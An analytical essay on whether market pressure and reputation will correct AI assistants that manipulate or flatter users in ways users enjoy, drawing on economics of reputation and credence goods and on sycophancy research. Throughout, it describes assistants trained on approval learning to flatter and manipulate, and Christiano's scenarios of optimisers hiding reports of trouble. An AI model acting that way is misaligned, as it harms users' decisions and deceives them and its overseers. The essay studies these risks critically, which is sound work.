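# Why manipulation that pleases users may escape market correction

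## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text which words are likely to come next. Market correction is the process by which a firm fixes its product because dissatisfied customers complain or go to a competitor. This process gives firms a commercial reason to fix assistants that give bad answers, but it seems less likely to remove manipulation that people enjoy, because pleased customers have nothing to complain about.

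Users' pleasure matters so much because of how firms build assistants. A model that has only been trained on text makes a poor assistant, so its makers train it further in a stage they call post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Engineers train the model on examples of ideal responses, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the high-rated responses more likely and the low-rated ones less likely. The scores, called reward signals, can reflect whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, among other things. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores derive from people's ratings.

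Before a release, the firm usually runs an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use. Users' approval can therefore affect both what training rewards and the evidence for release. OpenAI has other checks at both stages, but a fault that users like has an advantage at each.

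### Persuasion, sycophancy and manipulation

Suppose a user asks an assistant about her plan to leave a salaried job and open a café. A reply that estimates the café's revenue, shows that rent would take up half of it and convinces her to find a cheaper site is honest persuasion. A reply that calls the plan wonderful because she plainly loves it, and leaves out the rent, is sycophancy, which is agreement, flattery or validation at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. If she has mentioned feeling overlooked at work, a third reply might tell her that friends who doubt the café feel threatened by her talent and that waiting would prove them right. This reply is manipulation, even if it delights her, because it exploits her hurt pride and gives her no reason to think the café will make money.

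In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by how each influences a person. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that she can examine and reject, while manipulation bypasses her reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The study also distinguishes process harm, which is the damage to her ability to decide for herself, from outcome harm. Process harm occurs whenever someone manipulates her, but outcome harm occurs only if she changes her mind or conduct to her own detriment. If the café thrives, the would-be owner has suffered only process harm, and nothing will prompt her to look back at the conversation.

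The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the distinction between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious in practice, with researchers disagreeing about how to tell them apart. One disagreement is over intent. Akbulut and colleagues write of deliberately circumventing a person's reasoning, whereas Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat intent as one of four axes along which definitions vary, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. They warn that a system trained on approval, clicks or watch time could learn to manipulate people even if no designer wanted it to. A definition without intent is more useful for a question about markets. Under that definition, manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or false beliefs instead of giving good reasons. User-pleasing manipulation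 is the kind that leaves the person satisfied, so ratings and continued use go up.

Sycophancy overlaps with manipulation but isn't the same thing. Opening praise that everybody skips is sycophantic but influences nobody, and a hard sell can be manipulative while annoying its target. Researchers have also measured sycophancy in very different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false factual claims, endorsement of what a user did in a personal quarrel, support for existing political views, and failure to question how a user has framed a request for advice. A result about factual errors may not hold for quarrels. Evidence about sycophancy is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to the wider worry about manipulation.

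### Four steps from a fault to a repair

Customers' displeasure leads a firm to fix a product only if users notice a harm, trace it to the product, and complain or leave, and the firm then feels the loss. The users' steps resemble a model from the sociology of law in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, where Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) called the stages naming, blaming and claiming. In their example, asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when shipyard workers stopped taking it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Felstiner and his colleagues suggested that naming may be the critical stage. They noted that most potential disputes disappear early because people do not perceive an injury, do not hold anyone responsible for it, or grumble about it only to friends.

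Visible defects are faults that a user can recognise and trace to the product, and the market can correct them easily. For example, a shopkeeper asks an assistant to total her invoices and gets a figure that is too high. It does not match her bank statement, and when she adds up the column again in a spreadsheet, she can tell that the assistant made the error. She clicks thumbs-down or tries a different assistant the next month. The firm can reproduce the error, count how often it occurs and check that the rate falls after a repair.

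Warm encouragement of a bad business plan is harder for the market to correct. A café owner is pleased with the encouragement and clicks thumbs-up. She signs a lease, and fourteen months later the café closes. She notices the lost money, but market correction can't begin until she also sees the encouragement as a harm. She could instead blame the rent, a bad winter, or her own inexperience, and the decision was hers, since the assistant only agreed with it. If she does come to blame the assistant, she has little to point to except its tone. The firm's records show months of frequent, well-rated conversations and then a cancelled subscription, which looks like the cancellation of anyone short of money. Her feedback may even reward the wrong behavior, since an assistant that had dwelt on the rent might well have earned a thumbs-down.

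Invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose a thousand users meet each fault, and one in three of those who notice a harm and blame the assistant complains or leaves. If 90 per cent notice the wrong sum and 90 per cent of those blame the assistant, 270 users put pressure on the firm. If 10 per cent come to see the encouragement as a harm and 30 per cent of those blame the assistant, only 10 users put pressure on the firm. Because the proportions multiply, stiffer competition at the last step does little to correct a fault that few users recognise as a harm. Each of the 10 would have to cost the firm 27 times as much as each of the 270 to produce equal pressure.

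### The case for relying on the market, and the reply

A defender of market correction can accept this arithmetic and still expect the market to fix the problem. An assistant is of little use to someone who distrusts it, and a user who catches it flattering her about a café has reason to doubt what it tells her about her taxes. Customers who buy assistants for their work may pay more for accuracy than anyone pays for praise. Users can also compare rivals easily by putting the same question to two assistants within a minute, which they cannot do with two banks or two surgeons. And scandals do damage out of proportion to the number of complainants. Ten angry customers can matter more than 270 if one of them reaches a newspaper, and OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it in April 2025.

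In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard opening messages to the chatbot they were studying and to 54 other models from eight companies. They found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. In their experiment with 1,500 participants, people found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. They were also less willing to use it again, though this difference was statistically weak. Both results are also evidence against the view that companies are competing to flatter users and that users reward them for it.

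Conlon and Schwardmann caution, however, that their participants did not necessarily dislike sycophancy, since existing models may already supply about as much validation as users want. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if the consideration supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed that leaning. Competition may therefore keep sycophancy at the level users like best, even if a different level would serve them better.

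The main reply to the defender is that successful manipulation tends to go unnoticed, and trust, rivalry and scandal can correct it only if people notice it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes the most dangerous and effective manipulation as the kind whose target does not fully realise how or why her judgement is changing. Carroll and colleagues likewise treat covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of the influence, as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion. A market that reliably punishes the flattery people catch also has a selection effect, because it removes clumsy flattery and leaves whatever they do not catch. Complaints would therefore fall whether the problem were disappearing or becoming subtler.

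This reply is strong, but it proves less than it may seem to. Manipulation has to escape notice only while it is working, and a user who finds out a year later can still complain. The chain can also break without ignorance, because some people see the flattery and welcome it. Their case raises the question of what counts as a harm. Felstiner and colleagues faced this question in their own field, because a researcher who counts injuries that the injured have not perceived has to choose somebody's definition of an injury. Anyone who says that a contented user has been harmed needs a standard other than her contentment. A reasonable one is whether she would still stand by the belief after learning how she came to hold it, which the café owner presumably would not.

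### Christiano's version of the worry

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), described this worry in 2019, before the popular chatbots appeared, in the first part of *What failure looks like*. He distinguishes goals that can be pursued by trial and error from goals that cannot. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice cannot do this, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty and increasing her knowledge, and between raising her reported satisfaction with life and helping her to live well. He argues that machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it can search a vast number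 of strategies for whatever scores well on the thing that is easy to measure.

For companies, this means that profit is a tolerable proxy for value to consumers for some time, and then stops being one. "Eventually this mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft", he wrote. He conceded that for a while people will recognise such problems, improve the proxies and impose restrictions as needed. He expected this to stop working when fixing the measures becomes too complex for human reasoning. People would then hand the job to the same kind of trial-and-error optimisation, which would itself be aimed at some easily measured target. In a later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, automated financial advisers put clients into a Ponzi scheme, and people respond by penalising any advice that later turns out to be fraudulent. Each repair of this kind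 is sensible, but together they produce a system built to ensure that "there are never any reports of trouble", whether or not there is trouble.

Christiano's scenarios describe an economy that has handed most of its decisions to machines, and he offers no data for them. He also says that the later story assumes a harder alignment problem than he expects. How the scenarios apply to present assistants depends mostly on timing. A firm that finds a flattering model and repairs it is doing what he predicted for the early period, so one such repair neither refutes him nor supports his forecast of what comes later. A series of repairs would be more informative, especially if each took longer than the last or relied more heavily on automated judges that nobody could check.

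### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who doubt that the market will correct user-pleasing manipulation often conflate three claims: that users do not notice it, that the firm's metrics do not detect it, and that firms prefer not to know. Each can be true while the others are false, and the remedies differ. For example, warning users does not fix a bad metric, and improving the metric helps little if the firm would rather not look at it.

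Some users do notice manipulation, so the claim that users do not notice is false as a universal statement. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and some 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering the second half of 2025. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup gave it deliberately weak business ideas, saw it support them all, and reported switching to Grok, a rival assistant. Another had been sure that a project would succeed, later realised that this confidence came from flattery, and gave the project up. The researchers found these people by searching for words related to sycophancy on a forum for enthusiasts, so the study cannot show how often users notice. A trial in which ordinary users met assistants with known amounts of manipulation would give far stronger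 evidence against the claim if most of them identified the manipulation without a hint, or took back their good ratings after seeing how the advice turned out.

Metrics can fail even where users are alert. One of the Reddit users described learning to skip the compliments and go straight to the content. That person noticed the flattery but kept using the product, so the usage figures would not show it. A firm could also detect manipulation that no customer has spotted by testing for it directly. The claim would be weakened if an ordinary commercial measure, such as ratings or the share of users who return, worsened as manipulation increased and did so before any outsider raised the alarm. The lower enjoyment scores in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment are a small example of this. However, their sycophantic chatbot was much more sycophantic than existing models, and a subtler change might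 not have affected the scores. Counting manipulative phrases is not a safe substitute for these measures. In studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

The claim that firms prefer not to know is about motive, since a firm can miss a problem without wanting to. Spending money to look for the problem, publishing unwelcome results and accepting lower use to fix it would all count against the claim. Google DeepMind's study is modest evidence against it, since the company tested its own Gemini 3 Pro and reported that the model could manipulate people when prompted to. But the researchers gave the model a hidden goal rather than measuring whether the everyday product pleases its users into bad decisions, and the company lost no customers by publishing.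 Internal records of managers declining to measure a harm that their staff had raised would strongly support the claim, but outsiders seldom see such records. Carroll and colleagues observed that researchers need the owner's permission to monitor a deployed recommender system, which chooses what people see online, and that they rarely get it because the findings might hurt the owner's reputation. Such refusals could come from a preference for not knowing, but they could also come from ordinary caution about privacy and competitors.

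## How reputation keeps firms honest, and when cheating pays

Economists usually use reputation to explain why a firm would repair a fault that it has discovered but its customers have not noticed. People pay more for a brand they trust, so a trusted firm earns extra profit each period for as long as the trust lasts. This extra profit is called its reputation rent.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how large this rent must be to keep a firm honest. Their model leaves out courts and regulators. It assumes that managers want only wealth and place "no value on honesty per se", and that customers communicate perfectly, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses every buyer in the next period.

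Even perfect communication among buyers is not enough to keep firms honest. Suppose a good jacket costs $100 to make and a bad one $60, and buyers cannot tell them apart until they have worn them. If competition pushes the price down to $100, an honest maker earns no profit, so it loses nothing when customers leave. A maker that sells a bad jacket at the same price earns $40. Every maker therefore cheats. Buyers come to expect this and offer only $60, so nobody makes good jackets. Klein and Leffler's solution is a price above the cost of making a good jacket. At $110, an honest maker earns $10 on each jacket for as long as buyers trust it, and cheating puts that future income at risk. They compare the premium to "protection money" that customers pay for honest treatment.

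Rivals drawn by the high profits cannot undercut the price, because buyers take a low price as a sign of a bad jacket. Firms compete by spending the premium on things they cannot resell, such as advertising or an expensive shop sign. This spending works like collateral, since its value is lost if the firm loses its good name. Even advertising with no information in it can therefore reassure buyers, who see that the firm has a lot to lose.

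Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result by looking at the money a seller can make by cutting quality "before buyers catch on". An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), gives a formula for the lowest price that keeps a firm honest. The price equals the cost of the good product, plus the interest rate times the saving from making the worst product instead. With an interest rate of 10 per cent a period, the jacket must sell for at least $104, because $4 a period for ever is worth the same as the $40 the firm could save today by cheating. The $4 premium also repays the $40 the firm lost as a newcomer, when it had no reputation and had to sell its first good jacket for $60.

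The premium needed to keep a firm honest rises sharply when buyers are slow or unlikely to detect bad quality. If buyers take five periods instead of one to discover a jacket's quality, Shapiro's formula raises the premium from $4 to about $24. If they have only a 1 per cent chance of discovering it, the premium rises to $400. Few people would pay $500 for a jacket that costs $100 to make, so most would settle for the bad one. Yet buyers need reputation most when they cannot judge quality for themselves. *Seller Reputation*, a survey by Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), makes this point about goods whose quality is hard to measure and impossible to specify fully in a contract. Advice from an AI assistant is clearly such a good. It is often also a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it, whereas Klein and Leffler's buyers always find out eventually.

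### A simple honesty condition

The one-line condition below illustrates the same reasoning. It does not appear in this form in either work, but it gives Shapiro's premium when discovery costs the firm its whole rent.

A firm earns a reputation rent R each period. By cheating for one period it gains an extra amount g. With probability q its customers find out, and from the next period on it loses a share L of its rent for good. The firm values money one period away at a fraction d of money today. Next period's loss is therefore worth dLR today, the loss after that d²LR, and so on, which adds up to L × dR/(1−d). Honesty pays when the gain is no larger than this loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it:

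g ≤ q × L × dR/(1−d)

A firm that plans to cheat every period until customers find out faces the same condition, because it makes the same choice each time.

If d = 0.9, the whole future rent is worth nine times one period's rent, R. If discovery destroys all of it (L = 1) and cheating brings in 10 per cent of R, honesty pays when q is above about 1.1 per cent. At q = 50 per cent, the expected loss from cheating is 4.5R, which is 45 times the gain. At q = 1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.09R, slightly less than the gain, so cheating pays. If discovery destroys only a fifth of the future rent (L = 0.2), the threshold for q rises to about 5.6 per cent.

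These numbers give some support to people who trust the market. A firm with a valuable name should behave well even if customers discover its cheating only one time in fifty, as long as discovery is expensive for the firm.

User-pleasing manipulation weakens both parts of the deterrent. It lowers q because contented users have little reason to look for a fault. L also falls, because some users who notice the flattery stay anyway, as the Reddit user who skipped ChatGPT's compliments did, and others may expect a rival assistant to be no better. If q falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent and L from 1 to 0.2, the expected loss falls by a factor of 250, from 4.5R to 0.018R, which is far less than a gain of 0.1R from cheating.

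These values are invented, and L could be higher. A person who learns that an assistant has played on her hurt pride might feel more betrayed than one who finds an arithmetic error. Klein and Leffler add that a firm selling many products risks its whole reputation on each of them, provided that customers who feel cheated by one product buy less of the others. Google would then risk losing some of its search and email business if its assistant damaged its reputation. But Klein and Leffler also expect reputation to fail to keep firms honest where a cheat can greatly expand output at little extra cost, as with printing money. An assistant lies somewhere between jackets and banknotes, because a firm can send a more flattering version to every user in a single update but still pays for the computing power behind each reply.

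The condition also assumes that someone at the firm weighs the gain against the risk. But a system trained on approval may learn to manipulate people without anyone choosing it, as Carroll and colleagues warned. A firm cannot avoid a fault it does not know about, so fear for its reputation can only affect how hard it looks for faults and whether it fixes the ones it finds.

### Why firms run down trust

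A firm with a good reputation can still decide to cut quality, sell at the old price for a while and then leave the market. Shapiro calls this milking a reputation. The table shows how changes in the firm's circumstances affect the worked example. In every row, cheating brings in 10 per cent of one period's rent.

| Change to the example | Lowest q at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| None (d = 0.9, L = 1) | 1.1% |
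| Customers cannot easily leave (L = 0.2) | 5.6% |
| The firm discounts heavily (d = 0.5) | 10% |
| A manager counts only the next two periods' losses | 5.8% |
| The rent grows by 5% a period | 0.6% |
| Everyone knows that this is the firm's last period | No value is high enough |

Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting demand to rise needs a smaller premium to stay honest, since it has more future income to lose. This should restrain AI companies while their markets are expanding, and the restraint should weaken as growth slows.

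Firms that urgently need cash act as if future profits mattered little. Matsa's *Running on Empty* (2011) used the price surveys behind the US consumer price index to measure how often supermarkets ran out of goods, and found more empty shelves at firms with heavy debts. *Missing in Aisle 5* (2011), a Kellogg Insight article about the research, puts the increase at 8 to 9 per cent. According to the article, Safeway borrowed heavily in 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. This saved $19 million a year but, by Matsa's estimate, reduced long-run profits by about $68 million. The article calls the loss more than three times the saving, but the saving is yearly and the article gives no period for the loss, so the size of the mistake is uncertain. Safeway's shoppers could see the empty shelves, so even an obvious fault may survive if a firm needs money now more than it needs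 loyal customers later.

Debt also affects safety. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or closer to financial distress, had more frequent and more severe product recalls. Two of their tests used sudden falls in a whole industry's cash flow, which makes it less likely that the link exists only because badly run firms both borrow more and make worse products.

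The last row of the table comes from an argument in Klein and Leffler. If everyone can foresee a firm's final period, the firm will cheat in it because it has no future sales to protect, so customers will refuse to pay for quality. That leaves the firm with no future sales to protect in the period before, so it will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If customers know only that the firm will close some day, the premium can still keep it honest. A firm that privately expects to fail is more dangerous because its customers still trust it.

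Evidence from eBay, where buyers publicly rate sellers, fits this account but doesn't prove it. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that sellers received more negative feedback just before they left the site than over their whole time there. They may have been exploiting their good reputations before leaving. They may also have left because of the bad ratings, since sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave. The same study found that buyers react strongly to faults they can see. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5 per cent to shrinking by 8 per cent. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) concluded that when eBay's reports on sellers became more accurate, the market improved mainly because sellers behaved better, not because bad ones left.

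Fear of losing customers also kept quality up in supermarkets. *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (Matsa, 2011) found that competition from Walmart reduced the rate at which stores ran out of goods by about a third. Shoppers who had been stuck with one store could now go elsewhere, which means a higher L in the condition. The finding covers an industry rather than a single firm, and the stores may have feared losing sales more than losing trust. It is still good evidence that competition improves quality when customers can recognise the fault.

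### Discovery that comes late and all at once

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, shows how long a firm can go on cheating. *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020), the FDIC OIG's notice of the bank's settlement with the US government, reports that between 2002 and 2016 unrealistic sales goals led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without customers' consent. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in its summary of the settlement that top managers of the retail division knew of such practices as early as 2002. Staff forged signatures and moved customers' money into accounts the customers had not asked for. They also altered customers' contact details so that customers would not learn of the accounts and the bank could not reach them for satisfaction surveys.

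The staff were directly lowering q in the condition. A firm whose assistant flatters users does not need to keep them out of a satisfaction survey, because their answers would be favourable. Wells Fargo also had more to fear from discovery than a firm whose users enjoy the fault, because its customers would have objected as soon as they understood what had happened.

After the misconduct was discovered, Wells Fargo first paid $185 million in a 2016 settlement over as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. In 2020 it paid $3 billion, about 16 times as much, but delay alone did not cause the increase, because the later payment also resolved a criminal case. The money went to public authorities, which Klein and Leffler's model leaves out, so the figures do not show how much business the bank lost. The case is better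 evidence that discovery can come late than that the market corrected the bank.

A late scandal can still deter cheating. In the example with d = 0.9, L = 1 and a gain of 10 per cent of R a period, honesty remains the better choice even if the firm could cheat for 22 periods before certain exposure. With L = 0.2, it remains better for up to 10. A low chance of discovery protects a cheat much more than a long but certain delay does. Delay does reduce the threat, because a scandal has to grow by about 11 per cent a period to weigh as much as one today, so after ten periods it must cost nearly three times as much. Scandals may well grow this fast if victims accumulate and the firm has to explain a cover-up as well as the original offence. Volkswagen's emissions cheating came to light only after years of sales.

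The condition also assumes that customers discover a period's cheating immediately or never, but cheating often leaves evidence that can be found later. If customers have the same chance q of uncovering past cheating in every later period, they eventually discover it, and the value of q at which honesty pays falls from 1.1 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. This may apply to assistants, because their conversations leave written records, unlike most sales talk. But the records hurt the firm only if somebody reads them and recognises a harm.

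Lasting evidence discourages a first offence, but it gives a firm that has already cheated less reason to stop, because the firm faces exposure either way. Another year of cheating brings another year's gain and may add little to the eventual disgrace. Fourteen years of false accounts fit this pattern, although nothing in the settlement shows that managers reasoned this way. An AI company that discovers its assistant has been manipulating users for some time would face a similar temptation to do nothing, particularly if a repair would draw attention to the past manipulation. That temptation is weaker if customers treat a prompt confession more kindly than a leak.

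The people who make a firm's decisions may also not bear the losses that follow. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's figures bears little of a loss that arrives ten years later, and directors may not hear of the problem at all. Wells Fargo's board said it did not know that the bank had fired 5,300 employees over five years for sales abuses until the authorities announced the 2016 penalty, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. Wells Fargo (2017) then announced that the board was recovering a further $28 million from John Stumpf, its former chief executive, and $47 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail division, bringing its actions on executive pay to more than $180 million. The prospect of losing past pay can make managers care about losses that arrive after they leave, but only if somebody eventually discovers the harm.

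## Why reputation can reward telling customers what they want to hear

Klein and Leffler's jacket makers earn a good reputation by making good jackets, because every buyer eventually finds out how well a jacket wears. People who take advice often never find out whether it was good, so they have to judge the adviser by something they can observe, such as whether the adviser agreed with them.

### Which answers a user can check

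Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson (1970) separated search goods, which buyers can judge by inspection before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) added credence goods, which buyers cannot judge even after using them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) attributes this difficulty to customers not knowing what quality they need. A driver whose mechanic installs a new engine can tell that the car runs, but not whether a small adjustment would have been enough.

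An AI assistant belongs in all three classes, depending on what a user asks of it. Users can compare prices and voices before they subscribe. A user who asks for code can run it and know within seconds whether it works, although she may not notice a security hole in it for years. A plan for a café takes months to judge, and the results depend on much besides the advice. A user who asks whether to leave her husband will never see the life she would have had by choosing differently.

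One subscription covers all of these uses, so a user's trust in the answers she can check may extend to those she cannot. A month of working code may persuade her to trust the assistant about her marriage, although coding skill is weak evidence of candour on that subject.

### Why agreement looks like competence

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) studied this problem in the news business. In their model, readers are rational and want only the truth, while newspapers want only profit. Suppose a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor sources. A newspaper that cares about its reputation for accuracy will therefore hesitate to print such a story, even if its editors believe it.

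An adviser can gain reputation by agreeing with what a customer already believes. Suppose a user is 80 per cent sure that her plan for a café is good. She consults an adviser who may be strong, meaning right 90 per cent of the time, or weak, meaning right 60 per cent of the time. She thinks the two equally likely and assumes that both report what they find. She therefore expects a strong adviser to call the plan good 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 for good plans judged correctly, plus 0.2 × 0.1 for bad plans judged wrongly), and a weak adviser to do so 56 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Hearing "good" raises her belief that the adviser is strong from 50 per cent to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.56), or about 57 per cent. Hearing "bad" lowers it to 0.26/(0.26 + 0.44), or about 37 per cent.

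The user reasons correctly when she thinks less of the adviser for warning her. Given what she believes about the plan, a poor adviser is more likely than a good one to contradict her. Yet the warning is useful, because it lowers her confidence in the plan from 80 per cent to about 57.

Advice does not become honest again just because users may come to expect flattery and discount it. Suppose strong advisers always report honestly, as Gentzkow and Shapiro assume of the best newspapers. A weak adviser can then pass for a strong one by suppressing about 41 per cent of its unfavourable findings, so that it calls plans good 74 per cent of the time. Once users expect this, agreeing with them no longer improves an adviser's reputation, and warning them no longer damages it. But if users went back to expecting honesty, the reward for agreeing would return. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that everyone,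 including the newspapers, can be worse off in such an equilibrium than if the papers had to report what they found.

Survey evidence fits this account. In a 2002 survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30 per cent of self-described conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, against fewer than 15 per cent of liberals. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. But these answers don't show why people trust sources that agree with them. People could be reasoning as the café owner does, or they could enjoy hearing that they are right. The two explanations lead to different predictions about competition.

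### What happens when the truth comes out

Now suppose the café fails and the user learns that the plan was bad from the start. If the adviser warned her, her belief that it is strong becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. If it called the plan good, her belief falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20 per cent. Flattery is therefore better than honesty for the adviser's reputation only if she never learns the truth.

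The table shows how likely the customer must be to learn the truth for an adviser who is certain the plan is bad to do better by saying so.

| User's confidence in the plan | Belief that the adviser is strong after "good" | Belief that the adviser is strong after "bad" | Chance of learning the truth above which a warning pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 57% | 37% | 33% |
| 95% | 59% | 25% | 46% |

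An adviser has no reason to flatter a user who is undecided. Confident users, who may most need a warning, penalise it most. The adviser's own doubt strengthens the incentive to flatter them. If the user is 80 per cent sure that a plan is good and the adviser is only 75 per cent sure that it is bad, a warning helps the adviser's reputation more than agreement does only if the user has at least about a 50 per cent chance of learning the truth.

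These thresholds are far higher than the 1.1 per cent in the first example of the honesty condition, because that firm had a large income to lose and could not improve its reputation by cheating. Here, flattery improves the adviser's reputation until the truth emerges.

Advice also affects whether a user learns the truth, whereas Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper model assumes that readers are equally likely to learn the facts whatever the paper printed. A user who heeds a warning never opens the café, so she never learns that the warning was right, and her belief in the adviser stays at 37 per cent. If she always heeds warnings, she tests the advice only when she is flattered, and her chance of then learning the truth has to exceed about 54 per cent, instead of 33, before the adviser does better by being honest.

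Forecasters who get quick feedback seem to be honest. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite studies in which rain followed about 20 per cent of the time when American weather forecasters gave it a 20 per cent chance. That may be because people plan their days around the weather and insist on accuracy. Sport is a better test of the effect of feedback, because little depends on the predictions and readers have strong loyalties. The *New York Times* sports editors' picks for American football games from 1994 to 2000 showed no overall favouritism towards the two New York teams, after Gentzkow and Shapiro allowed for the betting odds. The final score exposes a biased prediction within days, whereas the user with a troubled marriage may never learn whether the advice was biased.

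### When an honest expert gives the wrong advice

In the examples so far, only weak advisers have a reason to mislead. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model an expert whose concern for reputation destroys the whole value of the service, even if the expert is honest. Wolitzky (2024) works through the story of a car mechanic in the lecture slides *Reputation in Markets*.

Suppose motorists decide one after another whether to hire a mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what is best for the customer, but a dishonest one replaces every engine. Later motorists can see which repairs the mechanic has made but not what the cars needed. If they see 100 engine replacements in a row, they will conclude that he is dishonest, and nobody will hire him again. After 99, an honest mechanic gets a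 car that does need a new engine. Replacing it would end his business, so he does a useless tune-up instead, which proves that he doesn't replace every engine.

Suppose a correct repair is worth 1 to the mechanic and a wrong one is worth −2. The useless tune-up then leaves him 3 worse off today than the correct repair would. If he values each period at 0.9 of the one before, as in the earlier examples, a future of correct repairs is worth 9, so he does the tune-up. But motorists can work this out too, so nobody hires him after 99 replacements. That gives him the same reason to avoid the 99th replacement, then the 98th and all those before it. As a result, nobody hires him at all, even if dishonest mechanics are very rare.

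The mechanic errs by doing whatever looks trustworthy, which may not be what the customer hopes to hear. If users suspect flattery, the same motive could lead an honest company to make its assistant criticise good plans. The model therefore undermines the general assumption that a firm that wants a good reputation will give good advice, but it does not predict flattery in particular.

The result depends on fairly special conditions. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) shows that for the result to hold, customers must be free to stay away, and every action that would attract them must carry some risk of looking like the work of a bad expert. The problem persists even if customers get some evidence about whether the repairs worked, as long as it is imperfect. It can disappear if enough experts are committed to honesty whatever the consequences, or if an honest expert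 can do something that a dishonest one would not, such as giving customers enough money.

### When rivals gain from the same fault

Competition might still correct a misleading adviser, because an honest rival could expose it. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2006) study a case where exposure is difficult, in which sellers hide features of a deal, known as shrouded attributes. The typical example, according to Dewatripont and Tirole's *The Morality of Markets* (2022), is an add-on that buyers do not expect to need but later have to buy at an inflated price. Hiding the add-on attracts more buyers, and the seller makes the extra profit later.

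Suppose a printer costs $100 to make, and each buyer who ignores the cost of ink brings in $40 of later profit on cartridges. Competition pushes the price of the printer down to $60. An honest rival sells its printer for $100 with ink at cost, and advertises the reason. But a buyer who understands the advertisement does best to buy the $60 printer and get cheap ink elsewhere, so the honest firm pays for advertising that benefits its competitor's customers.

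A company that warns people about flattering assistants could have the same experience. Users who learn to ignore the compliments, like the Reddit user who skipped to the content, may keep using the flattering assistant. The parallel is incomplete, however, because the printer maker keeps the $40, while most of what a failed café owner loses goes to her landlord and suppliers, and the AI company gains only the extra use or subscriptions that flattery brings.

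Dewatripont and Tirole, who study whether competition makes firms behave worse, call consumers "socially irresponsible" if a firm's bad conduct increases their demand for its product. One reason this happens is an internality, a harm that people's present choices cause them later. A patient may welcome an opioid prescription today and suffer from addiction afterwards. The other reason is that the harm falls on somebody else. In California's vehicle emission tests, for example, a false pass suits the driver while the neighbours breathe the fumes. Thomas Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that customers there were 30 per cent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their vehicle than to one that had failed it.

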